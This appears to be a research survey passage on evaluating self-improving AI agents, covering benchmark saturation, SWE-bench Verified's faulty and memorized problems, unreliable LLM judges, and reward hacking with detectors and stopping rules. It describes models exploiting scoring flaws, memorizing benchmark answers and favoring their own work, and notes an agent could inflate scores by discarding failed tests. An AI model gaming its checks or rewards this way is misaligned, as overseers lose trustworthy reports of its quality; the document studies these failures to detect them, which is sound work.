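Suppose the imaginary agent has an ability of 1. Of its 40 tests, 38 are easy, with a = 1 and b = −3, and it passes each 98% of the time. The other two are hard, with a = 2 and b = 1, and it passes each half the time. Each easy test provides 0.018 units of information and each hard one provides 1. The two hard tests therefore provide about 75% of the suite's information, even though the average score is above 38 out of 40 and the suite looks saturated. The agent could run the hard tests many times and keep the easy ones mainly to catch new faults.

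A pass rate near 50% isn't enough to identify a good item. A flaky test may also pass half the time, but better versions pass it no more often than worse ones, so its discrimination parameter, a, is near zero. A faulty item can even have a negative a, which means better versions fail it more often. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warns that flawed questions can promote weaker models and penalize better ones.

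Estimating *a* requires results from many versions of clearly different ability. An agent with five similar versions can't do this reliably, though it could add results from weaker and stronger models.

Informative tasks also stop discriminating as models improve. Sha and Zhao chose tasks using the weaker 60% of models and tested whether those tasks ranked the stronger 40% correctly. Choosing the tasks with the most varied results failed badly. Choosing 100 SWE-bench tasks to maximize ED gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.77 for random tasks.

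### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an earlier collection of software problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. A model sees the bug description and the code, but not the tests. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress.

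OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug description doesn't mention, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests also check for repairs to two others.

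The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems it found mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research group's guide to the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on September 1, 2026, above the 83.6% maximum that would apply if all 82 problems were impossible. At that score, the model failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, unless someone had repaired the tests.

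One possible explanation is that the models saw the problems during training. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's later history. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of both the description and the fix.

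OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, so the effect on scores is unclear. Newer models may also be better at guessing what a project's developers would want.

The next two models on Vals AI's leaderboard scored 96.4% and 96.2%. For these top three, the saturation index is 0.98, or 0.61 with all items counted. The index would show that the scores had bunched together, but people had to read the problems to find the faulty tests, and OpenAI had to question the models to find the memorized answers.

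The tests also passed many patches that maintainers would have rejected. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found this when it asked four maintainers from three of the software projects to review patches that had passed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An agent that replaces a saturated suite should therefore audit the new tests before relying on them. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset. An agent could keep the same records for its own suite.

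### From different models to successive versions

Leaderboards compare models from different developers, while an agent compares successive versions of one program, which usually differ much less and normally get similar scores when the program improves in small steps. Suppose the imaginary agent's last five versions passed 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 of its 40 tests. The published index would be 0.88, which counts as high saturation, even though 16 tests are still unsolved and the score has risen with every version.

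The agent also has better data than most leaderboards publish, because it can see the result for each item. In the earlier example, the model with 95% passed eight more of the 400 items than the one with 93%. If it passed eight items that the other model failed, and failed none that the other passed, chance alone would produce a result that good only 0.4% of the time. If it passed 28 that the other failed, and failed 20 that the other passed, chance would do so about 16% of the time. The index is the same in both cases, so an agent with item-by-item results should use those instead.

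If both versions of the agent run on the same underlying model, both can draw on the same answers memorized in training. This may not favor either version, but a test that both pass from memory can't separate them. Switching to a new model makes the problem more serious, because a higher score may then reflect only what was in the new model's training data.

OpenAI's method of auditing persistent failures suits agents well. The agent can collect the tests that no version passes in repeated runs and check whether each one requires something the task description doesn't mention. A person should confirm the findings before the agent removes any tests, because discarding tests it fails would raise its score without improving its work.

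## Experiments on judges that tie, waver or disagree

Even without trusted labels, an agent can check how often its judge's verdicts tie, change when the same question is repeated, or differ from another judge's. These checks are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out, because a judge can be decisive and consistent but still wrong.

### Scores that tie

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether a judge could pick the best of four answers to the same prompt. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 (now an old model), gave scores from 0 to 100 to answers for 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept. But choosing the highest-scored answer found the best one only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The judge's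 choices achieved 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have made over guessing.

Much of the 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and both the judge and the reference scored all of those answers low. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. This lower figure is the relevant one for an agent choosing between two versions of the same work.

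Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores. When it compared two answers to the same prompt, it gave both the same score in 66.5% of pairs, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers tied for the top score.

Suppose a gate adopts a candidate only if the judge prefers it to the incumbent. Write t for the tie rate and a for the share of the remaining verdicts that are right. If both are the same for good and bad candidates, the gate adopts a share (1 − t)a of the good ones and (1 − t)(1 − a) of the bad ones. Youden's J is the difference:

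J = (1 − t)(2a − 1)

In Landesberg's data, a was 67.6%, so J was about 0.12. Even if every untied verdict had been right, J would have been only 0.335. J therefore cannot exceed 1 − t, where t is the tie rate, and an agent can compute this limit without any labels.

Landesberg then showed the judge both answers together for each of 7,000 pairs and asked which was better. The values of J in the table follow from the formula.

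| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Untied verdicts that were right | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| J | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The judge had given both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where one was better. When it compared the answers directly, it gave a verdict almost every time, and 78.5% of those verdicts were right. Direct comparison therefore recovered much of the information that scoring had lost. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

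The choice of test pairs also matters. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main experiment, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. An agent that tests its judge on damaged versions of its own work will likewise overestimate the judge, unless the damage is about as small as the improvements it hopes to detect. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, all the answers came from one model, as an agent's would. The correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain.

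In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the information that coarse scores lose. On a five-point scale, the scores from Llama 3.1 70B conflicted with the same model's direct comparisons on 23.32% of pairs. They switched to a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, and the conflicts fell to 14.89%. On the original scale, for example, a judge that gives 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5 would output 4.4, while one that gives 90% and 10% would output 4.1. Without the averaging, both would output 4. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

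### Verdicts that reverse

Direct comparison also has a weakness, because the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open models which of two passages better answered a search query, then swapped the passages and asked again. Human graders had rated one passage in every pair higher. The models gave contradictory verdicts on 24% to 45% of the pairs. The rate was nearly a third when a top-rated passage was paired with an irrelevant one, and higher when the passages were closer in quality.

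Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 85% to 93% of the time. If the agent treats a reversal as a tie, the formula for J still applies. On one dataset, Qwen's consistent verdicts were right 92.7% of the time, but it reversed itself on 45.4% of pairs, which gives a J of 0.47. Mistral's were right 87.8% of the time, but it reversed itself on only 35.6% of pairs, which gives a J of 0.49. Qwen was therefore slightly worse at telling good passages from bad ones, even though its consistent verdicts were more accurate.

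The models' confidence barely reflected these errors and reversals. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its own verdict. For Gemma, the average on one dataset was 0.979 for correct verdicts and 0.963 for wrong ones. On about 75% of the contradictory pairs, confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders. All four models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger judges may reverse themselves less often.

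An agent can easily track two rates. The tie rate is the share of pairs to which the judge gives equal scores, and the reversal rate is the share for which swapping the order of the answers changes the winner. Measuring reversals requires one extra call per pair. A judge that always picks the first answer has a reversal rate of 100%, and one that picks at random has 50%. The constant judge on Wang and Qi's platform would have a tie rate of 100%. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer would have almost no ties or reversals, so low rates show only that a judge is consistent.

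A rise in either rate can mean that the judge is getting worse at telling candidates apart from the incumbent, or that the candidates have become more like it. To find out which, the agent needs to test the judge on a few pairs from its recent work in which a person has confirmed a difference. If the judge still separates those pairs, the new candidates are probably very similar to the incumbent.

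High reversal rates also leave a statistical gate with few usable verdicts. At a reversal rate of 80%, 40 comparisons yield only about eight, and a candidate would have to win all eight to pass PACE at its usual settings.

### What several judges add

When two judges give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30% of items, their average error rate is at least 15%. Agreement provides no such bound, because two judges that always agree may share every mistake.

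In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often this happens. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

To express shared errors as a number of judges, suppose each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. For n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

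n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. By the same formula, five such judges would be equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. Of the 319 unanimous verdicts, 90.9% were right. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved.

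People disagreed on many of the items in this experiment, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But Kohli found an effective number of 2.0 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, where the panel was much more accurate.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that weaker judges shared fewer of their errors. Five small open models, each with two prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.206 on preference pairs, so the ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.41. The leading models were right far more often, but their mistakes tended to fall on the same pairs.

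The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of open models was only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The effective number of judges therefore measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how accurate it is. A weaker judge that makes different mistakes may be more useful for raising an alarm than for voting.

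Judges' shared errors also affect how an agent should count evidence. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, one system appeared significantly better when every judge's vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each item counted once. If an agent using PACE treated eight judges' votes on one item as eight wins, their agreement on that item alone would be enough for it to adopt a candidate.

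Recent judges can be very accurate when they have a reference answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten current models questions, proposed answers and the verified right answers, and varied the prompts and the reasoning effort. On average, 96.5% of the verdicts were right. However, for 553 of the 600 items, they treated the verdict that at least 90% of the 60 set-ups gave as the right one, so a mistake that nearly all the set-ups shared would have counted as correct.

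Judge set-ups with similar accuracy also made different kinds of error. The share of a judge's errors that were wrong approvals fell by 28.9 percentage points with more detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models. An agent that changes its judge's model or prompt during a run could therefore make its gate much more lenient without a visible change in accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured a "switch rate", the share of items whose verdict changes when one design choice changes. An agent can compute this without labels by judging the same work with the old and new set-ups.

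Even if a panel's errors are fairly independent at first, they may become less so during a run, because the agent can learn to exploit the mistakes that all its judges share.

### Unclear questions and ignorant judges

Judges may disagree because the question has no single right answer. If half of all experts would prefer a short report and half a complete one, asking more experts won't settle which is better. Judges may also disagree because they don't know what experts would say, in which case expert labels help. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

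Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with a small statistical model. The judge predicts q, the share of experts who would choose each answer. The model gives this prediction a weight λ, measured as a number of expert labels. If n experts have already labelled the item and c is their count for an answer, the combined estimate of that answer's share is

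m = (λq + c) / (λ + n)

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two items, and λ is 5. The first item has no expert labels, while the second has ten, split five to five. The estimate is 50% for both, so a measure based only on the predicted split would give them the same uncertainty. But the standard deviation of the estimate is about 20 percentage points for the first item and 12.5 for the second, so the agent would learn more from another label on the first.

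Lail tested this on 3,113 items from the same collection that Kohli used, sending a tenth of them for further labels. Choosing the items on which the judge was most ignorant removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for those with the highest total uncertainty and 14.3 for those with the fewest existing labels. The fitted weight λ was close to five labels for nearly every item, so the method did little more than count labels. It may be more useful where a judge knows some kinds of work much better than others, but this experiment could not show that.

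Asking the judge how sure it was did not help. In another experiment, GPT-5.6-terra predicted the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 14.8 when the description was detailed and the model's predictions were nearly exact.

The agent should ask a person different questions depending on which of the two kinds of uncertainty it faces. If experts would disagree, the agent should ask what the criterion means, for example whether brevity matters more than completeness. If the judge lacks the knowledge to decide, the agent should ask for verdicts on specific items.

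### Letting a judge abstain

Selective judging accepts a verdict only when the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, and people's verdicts on a sample of similar work determine where to set it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose a threshold λ so that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the disagreement rate the user will tolerate. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which allows for an unlucky sample of human labels.

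The method starts with a very strict threshold and counts the disagreements among the calibration items that pass it. It uses that count to calculate an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate, then loosens the threshold step by step as long as the limit stays at or below α. With α and δ both at 0.1, a threshold that accepts 200 calibration items may include at most 14 disagreements. A threshold with no disagreements must still accept at least 22 items.

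Since raw confidence is a poor guide, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. If a cheap judge's confidence falls below its threshold, the item goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge meets its threshold, the system gives no verdict, and an agent could pass the item to a person.

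On Chatbot Arena, with 500 human labels and a target of 85% agreement, a system of three models that are now old gave verdicts on 63.2% of items and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate, without a safety margin, GPT-4 met the target in only 54.4% of splits. People also disagreed more on the items the system left undecided, where an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the other items. Some of the cases that reach a person will therefore be unclear questions that one more opinion can't settle.

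Passing an item to a stronger judge helps only if that judge makes different mistakes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that cheap decision models and LLM judges err on the same items, which limits how much passing items from one to the other can help.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, build the order swap into the confidence measure. They ask the judge for the probability that answer A is better, once in each order, and average the two. If the judge gives 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, the average is 0.5, which counts as maximum uncertainty. The confident reversals that Yu and colleagues found would therefore lead to abstention.

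SCOPE uses the loosest threshold at which calibration errors total at most α times the number of accepted items, minus one. With 200 accepted items and α = 0.1, it allows 19 errors, while Jung and colleagues' method allows 14. SCOPE's stated guarantee is weaker because it limits the error rate averaged over possible calibration samples, not the chance of a bad sample.

Even this weaker guarantee cannot hold for every judge. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time at every level of confidence. It will sometimes pass calibration by luck, and then 12% of its accepted verdicts will be wrong, above the 10% target. Jung and colleagues' method ensures that the chance of such a judge passing is at most δ.

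In the experiments, SCOPE met its target error rate on average. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, a small and now old model, with a target of 10%.

| Benchmark | Error rate without abstaining | Verdicts accepted | Error rate of accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 15.0% | 89.2% | 9.9% |
| MT-Bench | 24.8% | 50.4% | 9.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 22.1% | 46.6% | 9.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 32.6% | 20.0% | 9.4% |
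| JudgeBench | 40.0% | 11.4% | 5.9% |

The judge had to abstain on almost nine in ten items from JudgeBench, which contains hard reasoning and coding questions. An agent can treat a falling share of accepted verdicts as a warning that its judge is no longer good enough for the task.

### When the work being judged changes

These guarantees assume that the calibration items and the new items are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same source. The method can still work when the sources differ modestly. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from another, it met its target in more than 90% of runs.

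Larger changes can break it. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a related method that filters factual claims and found that its guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets when the calibration data came from a different source. Badshah and colleagues warn that a shift between benchmarks, a changed prompt or strategic behavior by models may weaken SCOPE's guarantee too. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers another way to certify verdicts, relies on the same assumption.

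In an improvement loop, the work changes with every adopted version, so labels from the first round can't certify verdicts in the thirtieth. The judge may remain confident while its errors increase, in which case it would not abstain more often. The agent therefore needs new labels for a random sample of the recent verdicts it would accept. To show again with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, it needs at least 22 of these labels, all agreeing with the judge.

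### Finding the best round of rice advice

*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human experts over a full series of revisions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice farmers based on data from 28 fields in Japan, then revised it ten times, adding new analyses each round. Twelve crop scientists and 14 LLM judges scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, without knowing which round each version came from.

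| Average score | Round 0 | Best round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (Round 3) | 2.64 |
| LLM judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (Round 4) | 5.18 |

The experts thought the final advice was worse than the first version, while the LLM judges thought it was better. A rule that accepted any version scoring at least 5 from the LLM judges would have accepted the version that the experts scored 2.64. But the LLM panel was good at finding the best round, which depends only on the order of the scores. Its top round was at most one round away from the experts' top round on each of the seven criteria and on their average.

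Single judges were much less reliable. The best, Gemini 3.0 Pro, came within one round of the experts' choice on seven of the eight series. The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, did so on only one, while a random guess would succeed about a quarter of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had also written the advice, so its result fits other evidence that models favor their own work, although with one run and 14 judges it could be a coincidence.

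Averaging seems to have removed errors that differed from judge to judge, such as picking the wrong round, but not errors they shared. On every criterion, the panel's average score was 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the experts'. Its scores for how well the advice considered costs also kept rising through most of the run, although the data contained no costs to support the model's economic claims. The crop scientists' scores on this criterion rose too, so expert ratings can also reward unsupported detail.

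Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend having experts score one pilot run, then keeping only the judges that pick the round the experts rated best and excluding models from the same family as the writer. In later runs, the agent would stop when the remaining judges' scores no longer improve, and an expert would check only the chosen version. They have not tested this on a second run, so it is unclear whether judges that did well on one set of rice advice would also do well on the next.

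## Experiments in which the score rises while quality falls

In the rice experiment, only the crop scientists' ratings showed that the LLM judges' scores had stopped tracking quality. A check for saturation would have missed the problem, because the scores were below the ceiling and still differed from round to round.

Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that the quality it stands for falls. Reward hacking is a broader term for getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, whether or not quality falls. On two reasoning tasks in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated.

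### A proxy and a trusted score

Measuring how a proxy score diverges from true quality requires both scores for a great many outputs, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained much smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

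One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

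R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at about 147 answers, and picking from more makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with up to 60,000 answers. With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and fell, but along a different curve.

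A fall in true quality as the proxy score rises points to noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, or to systematic errors that optimization can find, like the flawed checkers in the training experiments. If the proxy were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for luck, but true quality would still rise. If quality and noise had equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy would be a gain in true quality.

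A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward based on the model's KL divergence from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

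An answer that exploits a flaw in one of the models might get scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while an honest answer gets 1.5 from all five. The exploit ranks higher by the mean, at 1.8. The honest answer ranks higher by the lowest score and by the penalized mean, which is only 0.52 for the exploit when the penalty weight is 0.5.

Coste and colleagues also used the gold-model design, but in some experiments they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, neither of the two cautious rules showed overoptimization. With the noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over single reward models, but the plain mean overoptimized.

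With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

### Errors that every evaluator shares

If all five models had given the exploit a 5, all three rules would have given it a 5 too. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection an ensemble loses this way. In the simplest version of their analysis, each evaluator's error is the sum of a part c that all evaluators share and a part u of its own. With m evaluators, the variance of the error in their mean score is

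Var(c) + Var(u)/m

and their average disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, is

Var(u) · (m − 1)/m

Adding evaluators doesn't shrink the shared part, which doesn't appear in the disagreement either.

An error that all the evaluators share cannot be measured from the panel's scores alone. If every evaluator gives an answer an 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and they all overrate it by 3.

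The shared error does more harm when an agent searches through more candidates. If the agent keeps the best-scoring of n candidates, the ensemble's mean score exceeds that candidate's true quality by at most √(2v · log n) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the mean. This bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and it leaves out errors that affect all candidates equally. If each evaluator's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared among the evaluators, the bound for 32 candidates is 2.63 with one evaluator and 2.04 with five, and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 1.86.

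Afrin and Shihab also had five evaluators choose among 32 answers from a very weak model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answer with the highest mean score was correct for 10.0% of the problems, although 36.7% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Five evaluators together did 2.8 percentage points better than single ones (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and no other way of combining their scores was reliably better than the mean.

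Disagreement between evaluators might still help an agent choose what to learn from. To test this, Afrin and Shihab trained a small model on preference pairs from the prompts on which the evaluators disagreed most, and compared it with one trained on the same number of pairs from random prompts. In three repetitions, a separate judge scored the first model higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average gain of 0.023 is not reliable, since its 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, but three repetitions are too few to rule out a real gain.

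Both arms used the ensemble's mean for labels, so any error shared by all the evaluators would have entered the training data in both.

### Finding the onset in training logs

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when overoptimization began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector caught it in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built runs in which the starting point is known. One judge scored a small model's outputs against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and a second added a bonus of 0.5 to outputs with a particular superficial feature. They trained the model on the sum and used the first judge's score as the trusted score.

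They tried four features on each of two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus. On the benchmark closest to their training, all six models scored below a model trained without the bonus, and four scored below the model they started from.

The onset is the first step at which two measures, each averaged over five steps, both pass their thresholds. The measures are the gap between the rewarded score and the trusted score, and the share of top-scoring outputs that have the feature. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. Because the gap consists entirely of bonuses, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of outputs earned one. The definition marks when the exploit became common, which may not be when quality began to fall.

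Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. They tended to come earlier when the feature already correlated with good work at the start of training, perhaps because the model then learned both at once. Some onsets were much sharper than others. Across the 12 threshold pairs, one onset fell between steps 91 and 95, while another ranged from step 301 to step 443.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could find these onsets without seeing the trusted score or the bonus. Their detector is an agent that compares early outputs with late ones and forms a hypothesis about what has changed. It counts how often the change appears at different steps to narrow down when it began. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that reads three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

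| Detector | Model | Onsets missed, of six | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent | Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet | 0 | 45 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | 0 | 46 |
| Fixed monitor | Qwen3.5-plus | 3 | 72 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees the score | Qwen3.5-plus | 3 | 100 |

The averages leave out missed onsets. The two agents found every onset, while the fixed monitor, using the same underlying model, found only half. Being able to compare steps and count therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. Showing the monitor the rewarded score did not help.

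Wang and colleagues gave the detectors complete logs, in which the exploit was obvious by the end. A monitor watching a live run would have less evidence. They tested the detectors only on the six runs that contained an exploit, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and a detector that always reported an exploit would have caught all six.

### Stopping after repeated declines

A monitor can also watch a second score instead of reading the outputs. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) periodically tests the model on a benchmark that training doesn't optimize. After two declines in a row, it ends the run, frees the processors and keeps the best version so far.

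Zhang and colleagues tested it on a simulated computing cluster with 200 jobs. About 80% of the jobs trained a model against a learned reward, and in 60% of those jobs the benchmark score peaked partway through training and then fell.

| Stopping rule | Overoptimized jobs stopped | Other jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row on the outside benchmark | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
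| Stop every reward-trained job at 65% of its length | 100% | 64.5% |

The 1.5% false-stop rate includes jobs that aren't reward-trained, which never overoptimize in the simulation. We can tell because the rule in the last row stops every healthy reward-trained job, yet its false-stop rate is only 64.5%. Among healthy reward-trained jobs, EvalStop's rate is about 2.3%.

The training curves are also simulated, in a way that favors the rule. Healthy simulated runs improve until the end, so they seldom decline twice in a row, but a real run may level off. If its scores then varied only by independent noise, any three consecutive scores would have a one-in-six chance of declining twice, and about half of such runs would trigger the rule within six evaluations. Stopping would do little harm if the run had nothing left to gain, because the rule keeps the best version. In the simulation's noisiest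 setting, false stops rose to 14% and the rule caught only 70% of the overoptimized jobs.

Running the benchmark more often saved much more computation. Testing after every 5% of a job saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with 10% for every 15% and less than 1% for every 30%. The simulated peaks come 55% to 75% of the way through a job, so tests at 30%, 60% and 90% leave little time to detect two declines.

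### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a run begins, when a model will start exploiting a weakness in its scoring. They trained models on programming problems whose scoring had a known weakness, and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited it.

Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, that it exploits the weakness, and that it does something else. At each step, the simulator draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities and then adjusts them for every problem, because an exploit that earns a reward on one problem can spread to others. The sizes of these effects come from ten real runs of a small model. Running the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onsets.

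For eight new training set-ups with a larger model, the simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. For a cautious estimate of the earliest likely onsets, the simulator was only slightly better than the five runs.

The rate of exploits before training predicted the onset poorly. In one comparison, the model that exploited the weakness more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which in real training delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives.

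The simulator needs reference runs in which hidden tests have already identified the exploits, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody knows how to recognize. Its predictions also apply only to the pool of problems used in those runs.

### Information from outside the score

Every detector that worked used something besides the optimized score, whether the outputs themselves, a separate benchmark or hidden tests. This is expected from the analysis of shared errors, because an agent that records only its own scores can see them rise but cannot tell whether the work is improving or the errors are growing.

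Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, titles a section on this problem "Watch the relationship, not the rising score". Suppose the imaginary agent's first ten adopted changes raise its judge's score by ten points and a trusted score by six, and the next ten raise them by ten and zero. The first gap is no cause for alarm, because noise alone makes the trusted gain smaller than the judge's. The warning is that the ratio of trusted gain to judge's gain fell from 0.6 to zero while the judge's score kept rising at the same rate.

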